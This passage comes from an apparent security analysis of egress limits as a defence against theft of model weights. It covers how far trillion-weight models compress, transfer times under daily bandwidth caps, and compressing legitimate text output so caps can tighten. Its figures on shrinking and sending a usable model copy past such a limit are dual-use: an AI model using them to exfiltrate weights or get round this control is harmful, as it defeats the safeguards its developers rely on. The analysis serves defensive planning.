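For frontier models, this would be bad for the defender. Qwen2-1.5B, the model in the 1.15-bit experiment, had about 4,700 training tokens per weight, while a trillion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens has 15. If damage grew with the square root of tokens per weight, it would be about 18 times smaller in the large model. Damage usually falls by a factor of four with each added bit, so the large model at 2 bits should work about as well as the small one at 4. Kimi-K2.5's loss on science questions at 2.13 bits makes that hard to believe. It also requires extrapolating far beyond the models Kumar and colleagues studied. They fitted their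 formula mostly to models with 30 to 220 million weights and checked it up to 1.7 billion.

Later work disputes the cause. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantised hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. In the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3, quantisation error stayed nearly constant through about 10 trillion tokens, then jumped when the developers lowered the learning rate, as they usually do towards the end of training.

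The group also trained its own model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from 12 to 100 billion tokens. The error was about the same each time. The group also repeated the 2024 experiment with a schedule that held the learning rate constant for longer. With that schedule, the error did not grow with the amount of text at 160 million weights, and it grew more slowly than before at 70 million.

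Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trace the jump to the shape of the loss around the final weights. As the learning rate falls, the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights, so rounding them raises it more. Higher learning rates and averaging several versions of the weights reduced the error from rounding. A developer who makes these choices to serve a model cheaply at 4 bits probably also makes a stolen copy easier to compress.

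The amount of training text may still matter. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) studies models trained with both weights and intermediate results at 4 bits. The extra loss fell by 34% as the models grew from 74 to 594 million weights, and rose by 22% as the text grew from 10 to 100 billion tokens. This effect of text is far weaker than in the Pythia models. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also fits a law for precision, using models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights and at most 50 billion tokens. None of these formulas is supported by data from models near a trillion weights, so a defender shouldn't count on long training for protection.

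### The 4-bit baseline

Compression ratios usually start from 16 bits per weight, but several recent open models never appear in that format.

| Model | Weights | Released format |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | INT4 experts, about 4.5 bits with scale factors |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion | 4-bit integer experts |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | MXFP4 experts, 4.25 bits with scale factors |

In MXFP4, each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Moonshot AI used quantisation-aware training for *Kimi K3*, according to its model card, and NVIDIA adds that this began with supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use MXFP4 too. Converting between 4-bit formats does little harm. In *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, plain rounding from the official format lowered MMLU from 89.6% to 89.1%.

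The whole file is slightly larger than these rates imply, because some parts of the model are stored with more bits per weight. An inventory in *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a converted version of Kimi K3, lists only the routed experts as 4-bit, with the attention and output layers at higher precision. Kimi-K2.5 takes up about 595 GB for a trillion weights, or nearly 4.8 bits per weight.

A copy at 1.15 bits per weight is 13.9 times smaller than a 16-bit original, but only 3.5 times smaller than a 4-bit one. A defender who applies the 16-bit ratio to a 4-bit file can therefore badly underestimate the size of the copy. Dividing a 500 GB file of 4-bit weights by 14 gives 36 GB, or 0.29 bits per weight, which is half the lowest rate at which the retraining experiments report a benchmark score. Dividing it by 100, the top of the range that Brown and colleagues claim, gives 5 GB, or 0.04 bits per weight.

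Planning in bits per weight is therefore safer. Training at 4 bits doesn't seem to remove all the redundancy, since Kimi-K2.5 still works at about 2 bits. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses Kimi K3's experts to about 2.5 bits per weight, a rate at which 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 875 GB. But the recovery experiments all started from 16-bit models, and a model trained at 4 bits might respond differently when compressed to 1 bit.

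### Days under a limit of 100 GB

For a model with a trillion weights and an egress limit of 100 GB a day, the shortest transfer times are:

| Bits per weight | File size | Ratio to 16-bit / 4-bit original | Time at 100 GB a day | Evidence that the copy would be useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 GB | 4 / 1 | 5 days | Well supported; developers release models this way |
| 2 | 250 GB | 8 / 2 | 2.5 days | Well supported at a trillion weights, with some losses |
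| 1.15 | 144 GB | 13.9 / 3.5 | 1.4 days | Among recent models, supported on small ones only, after retraining |
| 0.58 | 73 GB | 27.6 / 6.9 | 0.7 days | Among recent models, supported on small ones only, with heavy losses |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 160 / 40 | 3 hours | Unsupported; inferred from weight error |

The ternary results, which cover models of up to 235 billion weights, would fall between the second and third rows, at about 2 days. Times grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 7 days at 2 bits and 4 days at 1.15 bits.

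These are worst cases, because they assume the entire allowance carries weights. On a busy service, answers to customers take up most of the allowance, and staff would soon notice if those answers stopped arriving.

### Text output and model size

A company can't set its limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Roy Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. If the limit were just high enough for that text, a thief who used the whole limit could take the weights in about a day.

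The text estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg assumes that half of those tokens were output and that OpenAI produces four times that amount. At two bytes per token, this comes to 4 TB a day. Rinberg gets 1 TB by counting a trillion tokens as 500 GB instead of 2 TB. A reader suggested in a comment on the post that only about a tenth of tokens are output, which would lower the 4 TB to 0.8 TB.

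According to the same comment, OpenAI's API handled 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of those were output, that is about 1.7 TB of output a day. Google handled about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025, which on the same assumption is nearly 7 TB of output a day across all its data centres. For model size, the comment cites Elon Musk's figures of 3 trillion weights for Grok-3 and Grok-4 and 6 trillion for Grok-5. Allowing for growth, it estimates 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB for the weights, and Rinberg largely agrees.

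Both ranges span a factor of ten, so sending a full-size model could take anywhere from a few hours to ten days. Compressing the weights shortens that time further.

Speech makes the limit looser still. Brown and colleagues consider users who receive ten pages of text a day and others who also receive 30 minutes of speech. The text takes about 30 KB, while the speech, at 32 kilobits per second, takes 7.2 MB, about 240 times as much.

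### Compressing legitimate text

Rinberg and four colleagues propose compressing the answers before they leave the secure environment, so the company can lower the limit. Their lossless method entropy-codes the text, using a language model's predictions as the token probabilities. The receiver runs the same model to decode the text.

On two collections of real conversations with chatbots, an ordinary small model compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size. Adapters trained for particular subjects lowered this to 0.09, or 0.10 when a program chose the adapter from the customer's question alone. At 0.09, 1 TB of daily text becomes 90 GB, so a limit of about 100 GB a day is plausible for a large text service, although it leaves little room for busy periods.

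Compressing text and compressing weights pull in opposite directions by equal factors. Let N be the number of weights, b the bits per weight of the copy, U the daily text in bytes, and c the share of its size that remains after compression. If the limit just fits the compressed text, the shortest transfer time in days is

T = (N × b / 8) / (U × c)

Halving b halves the time, and halving c doubles it. For a trillion weights and 1 TB of text a day:

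| Bits per weight | Text uncompressed | Text at 0.18 | Text at 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 hours | 2.8 days | 5.6 days |
| 2 | 6 hours | 1.4 days | 2.8 days |
| 1 | 3 hours | 17 hours | 1.4 days |

An elevenfold reduction in text thus cancels an elevenfold reduction in the weights. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 shrinks the weights about fourteenfold, which slightly outweighs the defender's gain from the best lossless text compression. Going from 4 bits to 1.15 shrinks them only about 3.5-fold, which leaves the defender about three times better off than if neither the text nor the weights were compressed.

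The defender can directly measure how far text compresses, but the size of the smallest useful copy of the model remains uncertain. Lossy compression could shrink the text further. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible reduced mathematics and programming answers to about 0.03 of their size, although customers would have to accept the shorter versions. The method based on yes-or-no questions reached 0.0006 to 0.004, but only on some problems.

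The limit has to fit all the traffic, including answers that compress badly. If half of the text shrank to almost nothing and the other half to 0.09 of its original size, the average would be 0.045, so the limit could fall by only another factor of two.

### A planning figure

One bit per weight is a reasonable planning figure for a frontier model. Researchers have shown that a recent trillion-weight model still works at two bits per weight, and the best recovery result on a small model is slightly above one bit. At one bit, the compression ratio is 16 for a 16-bit original, 8 for an 8-bit one and 4 for a 4-bit one. A cautious defender could plan for 0.5 bits to allow for unpublished methods and better recovery training. Planning for 0.1 bits would tighten the limit another fivefold based on a result that nobody has demonstrated.

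At 1 bit per weight, a copy of a trillion-weight model takes 125 GB. To make the transfer last 30 days, a defender would have to limit egress to 4.2 GB a day, far below the 90 GB a day that a service sending 1 TB of text daily needs even after lossless compression. An egress limit like Anthropic's can delay the thief by a day or two there, which helps only if staff can detect and stop the transfer in that time.

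The same control is much stronger for a model with few users. Rinberg estimates that a small team using models and agents sends out about 0.7 GB a day. Under a limit of 1 GB a day, a copy of a trillion-weight model at 1 bit per weight would take 125 days to send out, and a copy at 0.5 bits per weight would take about two months.
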